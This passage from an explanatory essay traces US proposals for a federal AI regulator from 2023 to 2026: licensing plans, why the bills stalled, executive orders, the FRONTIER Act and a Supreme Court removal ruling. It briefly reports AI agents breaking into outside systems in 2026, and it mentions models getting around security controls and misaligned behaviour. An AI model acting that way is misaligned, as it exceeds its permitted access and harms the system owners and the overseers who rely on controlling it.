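Microsoft proposed dividing the work between existing and new agencies along roughly these lines. Its policy paper *Governing AI* (2023), published nine days after the May hearing, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported "the establishment of a new regulator" to run it. But the paper proposed different rules for each of three layers of the technology.

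The top layer is made up of applications, such as a program that helps a bank decide on mortgages. Here Microsoft wanted existing agencies to enforce existing laws, and it thought that many areas needed no new ones. The middle layer is the models. Developers of the most capable ones would need a license, and to get it they might have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run
- assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
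- have their own staff and outside experts test it before release
- keep monitoring it afterward

The law would define these models by a compute threshold at first, and replace it with a capability threshold as soon as possible.

The bottom layer is the data centers that train and run the models. Microsoft wanted to license these too, which Altman had not proposed at the hearing. Operators would have to meet security standards and, for sensitive uses, check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They might also report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, which would help the regulator find developers that had not applied for a license.

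Microsoft and Google disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Microsoft's paper quoted with approval a Google recommendation that governments direct each industry's regulator to update its oversight for AI, so both companies wanted the FDA to oversee AI in medicine. They differed over whether to regulate powerful models before anyone had built products with them. Google's plan relied on advice from NIST at that stage. Google has since moved closer to Microsoft's position. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests an industry-funded regulatory organization for frontier AI under federal oversight.

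### Capture and the case for lawsuits

Hawley was skeptical of the agency for another reason. He told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and said this had been the American experience for a hundred years. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and suggested that Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, including through class actions.

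Altman thought people could already sue, but agreed clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that the plan would make many lawyers wealthy and that litigation "can take a decade or more". He also thought existing law had gaps. For example, it could deal with an individual false statement, but not so easily with someone who produced billions of them. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

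Hawley was right that the threat of lawsuits could deter AI companies, at least those with $100 billion to lose. But a small developer could cause more damage than it could pay for, and money is a poor remedy for harm such as a biological attack. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, however, and by September Hawley and Blumenthal were proposing both a licensing body and a right to sue.

Critics also accused the leading companies of wanting licenses in order to keep out competitors. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) predicted that Microsoft's plan would be controversial for this reason. Microsoft had built the supercomputer that OpenAI used to train its models, and it wanted the government to license both the models and the data centers. Marcus warned at the hearing of a system that would achieve little except to "keep out the little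 players" because only large companies could afford to comply.

Altman's exemptions would protect small companies, open-source projects and researchers who stayed below the threshold. They would do much less for a start-up trying to match OpenAI's models, because it would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Altman told Booker that very few companies could afford to train the most advanced models anyway, and he saw some benefit in having fewer of them to watch. If so, the license might have added little to the barrier that computing costs already created. But those costs could fall, and the license requirement would remain a barrier until the regulator moved the threshold.

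The exemptions also did not address Hawley's original worry about industry influence over the regulator. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Microsoft likewise promised to help governments set the threshold and conditions for a license. These offers were not sinister, since the companies had much of the relevant knowledge, but an agency that got its standards and candidates from the companies it licensed would have started in a weak position.

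### Who would have the expertise?

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, wanted an agency but was unsure it would work. He warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". He said that for every success in government regulation you could think of five failures.

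Microsoft's paper gives some idea of what a regulator would have faced. The company had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI just to oversee its own systems. The $500 million a year that Bennet and Welch hoped to authorize could probably have paid for that many people.

The shortage of experts was as much a problem for opponents of a new agency. Microsoft expected virtually every agency to need AI specialists, including the FDA to evaluate AI in clinical trials and the FAA to evaluate it in aircraft design. Google's approach would have spread the few available specialists across all of these agencies. A single agency could have kept more of them together, though the FDA would still have needed some of its own. Microsoft also suggested that regulators could use AI to do part of the work.

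Besides hiring staff, a new agency would have needed science that did not exist yet. Marcus told Booker that nobody had the tools to detect and label misinformation the way the senators wanted, and that researchers would probably have to invent new tools to spot a widespread rise in cybercrime.

### Was licensing feasible?

Some opponents rejected the principle of licensing. R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* recounts the free-market think tank's complaint that regulators would treat AI products as "guilty until proven innocent" and put them through a costly certification process. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* similarly listed a federal AI agency and licenses for advanced products among proposals that risked regulating before anyone understood the problem. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department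 of Commerce* (2023) argued instead that developers must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective. The disagreement is about who should bear the burden when a product's safety is uncertain. R Street's position makes sense for a product whose faults a company can correct after release, but much less sense for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Other critics doubted that the government could run a licensing system. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined common proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. In AI research, the alignment problem is the difficulty of getting a system to do what people intend, and they argued that regulation has a similar problem. People disagreed about which harms to regulate and how. Computer scientists were proposing technical solutions that might be illegal, while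 some of the rules lawyers proposed might be technically impossible.

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a summary of this research for policymakers, raised particular doubts about licensing. According to the summary, the government would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who needed a license, and standards for evaluating models before release, which would take "months, if not years, to establish". At worst, licensing would mainly burden groups with less money, which would hold back useful safety research and give a few rich companies more of the market.

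Supporters already wanted a new agency, so the need to create one was hardly an objection for them. The lack of standards, which Altman had acknowledged in June, was a much bigger problem. Altman's agency was meant for future systems and could have spent its first years developing standards, but Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing body was also to cover GPT-4, so it would have needed usable tests almost immediately.

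Stanford HAI had many of the same concerns about alternatives to licensing, such as registration, disclosure and audits. A government still has to define which models companies must register, and an auditor cannot certify that a model is safe without a standard for safety.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, was more optimistic. It proposed three building blocks, which madcatbureau's *Frontier Alignment Is Being Converted Into Compliance Infrastructure* lists as standard-setting, registration and reporting, and mechanisms for compliance. Licensing was one option for the third. This suggests that an agency could have avoided part of the feasibility problem by first collecting information about the most advanced models and developing tests, then refusing licenses only once it had standards to apply. Until then, it would have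 had little power to stop a dangerous release.

Guha and colleagues softened the objection in the December 2024 version of their article, where they concluded that the federal government could reduce the mismatch, to varying degrees, by designing rules with these limits in mind. That conclusion leaves room for an agency, but the United States has not tried this approach. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators, and according to the Hoover Institution, it expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing.

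## Why was no agency created, and what came instead?

None of the three 2023 bills reached a committee vote. Bennet and Welch's bill for a platform commission went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and the U.S. Congress record lists no later action. Warren and Graham's bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 and stopped there too, with no other sponsors. Lieu's bill for a study commission had ten cosponsors, five from each party, but the U.S. Congress record ends with its referral to the House Science Committee.

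All three bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn their proposal for a licensing body into a bill before then.

The two Senate bills stalled in committees that should have been friendly. Cantwell and Durbin, both Democrats, chaired the committees, and Graham was the senior Republican on Judiciary.

### Why did the bills stall?

Schumer gave one explanation on the day of the first forum. He told reporters that guests had mentioned licensing, testing and other approaches, but "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*. Opinions were divided over Blumenthal and Hawley's agency in particular. This is good evidence of a dispute about design, though Schumer was describing one day's discussion among invited guests, not how senators would vote. Senators who supported an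 agency were also divided, and two pairs of them had written competing bills.

The Senate's rules were another obstacle. Most legislation needs 60 votes there, and Democrats and their allies held 51 seats, so a bill for an agency would have needed Graham, Hawley and at least seven other Republicans. It would then have had to pass a Republican House. But a committee can approve a bill by a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule cannot directly explain why these bills never left committee. A reasonable guess is that the chairs saw little point in spending time on bills that would fail on the floor.

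Schumer also used up time by holding forums before writing legislation. The nine forums ran until December 2023, and he and his three co-hosts published their conclusions, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. They left committees to draft the bills and did not recommend a new regulator, but they asked committees to work out when the government should require a model to be evaluated before its release. They also proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. A guest at the first forum told Roll Call that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had suggested a fund of that size there.

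Delay does not fully explain why no agency was created, because the Commerce Committee did act on AI in July 2024. It approved a bill by Cantwell and others to give a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST. The committee did not act on Bennet's proposed commission. Cantwell and her colleagues apparently preferred to strengthen an institution that already existed and had no power over companies.

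The AI Safety Institute was part of a larger effort by the executive branch. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above a very high compute threshold and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. He could not use an order to create a licensing agency, because only Congress can give an agency the power to license. Instead, the order gave work to existing departments and encouraged independent regulators to use the authority they had. The Commerce Department announced the institute days after the order, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models.

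Members of Congress who worried about dangerous models could now point to an office that was studying such models. This probably eased the pressure for a new agency, but the evidence is circumstantial.

Industry's influence is also uncertain. Google, IBM and the Chamber of Commerce had argued for relying on existing agencies, and a bipartisan House task force took much the same position in its December 2024 report, which endorsed sectoral regulation and an incremental approach. Its members may have listened to the companies or may have found the argument convincing. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI and Microsoft had lobbied for a new agency.

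Lieu co-chaired the task force with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lieu had wanted a commission of outside experts to recommend a regulator, but the task force's study, conducted by members of Congress, advised working through existing regulators. The study also removed much of the reason for passing his bill.

Two days after the House report, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a stronger proposal, a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill had no realistic chance because the Congress would end in about two weeks. Its sponsors chose an office in an existing department over an independent commission, as did the sponsors of most later proposals.

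The 2023 bills had already expired when Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so his return cannot explain their failure, though it helps explain why nobody successfully revived them. Of the other explanations, disagreement over design has the best support, because it appears in both what Schumer reported and what the committees chose to pass.

### From licensing to voluntary testing

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still tested models by agreement with their developers. Congress spent much of that summer arguing about whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation.

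The executive order of June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It asked companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days before full release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In October Trump announced a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force can coordinate departments but cannot license or fine companies. Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cybersecurity (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

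### Altman and Musk change their emphasis

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, almost two years after he had proposed a licensing agency. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was as leading as Graham's had been in 2023, and Cruz had described an unattractive version of the idea. Even so, Altman's answer is hard to reconcile with requiring companies to obtain a license before release.

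In June 2026 Altman urged lawmakers to reject mandatory approvals and to put more money into testing at the Commerce Department, Stanciuc reported, citing people familiar with his message. He also wanted the government to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. These changes would have helped the government evaluate models without giving it new power to block them.

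OpenAI moved again three months later. On September 9 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The list in Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, included:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- incident reports, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
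- monitoring for misaligned behavior
- alignment evaluations that a developer must complete before deployment

Lehane then endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for the tests and audits in Altman's 2023 plan, but not for the licensing agency. A mandatory evaluation could work much like a license if a government official decided whether the model passed, but it would be a much weaker check if the developer or a private assessor decided.

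Musk's record is harder to follow. In 2023 he compared AI rules to seatbelts, which carmakers had resisted for years despite clear evidence that they saved lives. He supported a California AI safety bill in August 2024. In February 2025, while leading Trump's campaign to shrink the federal government, he said the country needed to "delete entire agencies". That remark fits poorly with his earlier prediction of an AI regulator like the FAA, though it was not about AI. He later proposed that rival laboratories review one another's models, which would leave most of the oversight to the laboratories themselves.

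### New proposals inside existing departments

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill proposed an evaluation program in the Energy Department instead of the independent body they had outlined two years earlier. Developers of the most advanced systems could not deploy them without taking part and giving the department the information it requested, but they would not have to pass the program's tests. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

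The senators pressed their leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, register large developers and receive reports of serious incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

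The under secretary would license private "independent verification organizations" rather than developers. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire one of these organizations to assess their precautions continuously. A second tier of large developers would publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Smaller companies that trained a covered model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks.

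The government could stop a model only in an emergency. The commerce secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

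If a regulator could not decide whether to allow a model, Altman's 2023 plan would have kept it off the market, while the FRONTIER Act would let the company release it. However, an emergency order under the Act could restrict a company's development and internal use of a model, activities that Bennet and Welch's commission would have struggled to regulate.

The sponsors' June discussion draft would have established CAISI in law and given its director many of these duties. The July bill gave them to the under secretary instead and left CAISI out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the change and doubted that a new office in the same department would improve on CAISI, which had just lost senior staff. The House Science Committee had approved a separate Obernolte bill to establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security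 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

Preemption caused a bigger fight. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill preempted a narrower set of rules, on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. California, New York and Illinois had already passed frontier safety laws on those subjects, so states would give up existing laws in exchange for a federal office that did not yet exist.

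Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Early that month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed no action beyond referral. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its recess, which lasted until after the election.

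On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would put an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department, which would give the regulator a clearer place in the government but keep it under a cabinet secretary.

### Could a commission still be independent?

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an independent agency instead. Congress can still create a commission, but a Supreme Court decision has made it much harder to protect one from presidential control.

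In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive power, which the president must control. An AI regulator would almost certainly do at least one of these things. The same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors, but it relied on the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would not share.

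The ruling would have left the text of Bennet and Welch's bill intact but weakened the fixed terms and party limit that their commission's independence depended on. A president could dismiss a commissioner at any time, or fire the two members from outside the majority party and leave their seats empty. Lieu's advisory commission would have been less affected because it had no power over companies.

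The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also restrain a president by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. These rules could make an AI regulator slow or unable to act. A commission without enough members could not approve new models if its job was licensing, or stop them if it relied on emergency orders.

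### Prospects in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 before then, the bills will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Solender reported that Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which could mean another round of study before a bill.

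Trump remains the main obstacle. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November he was saying he did not mind guardrails, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. If he vetoed a bill to create a regulator, its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.
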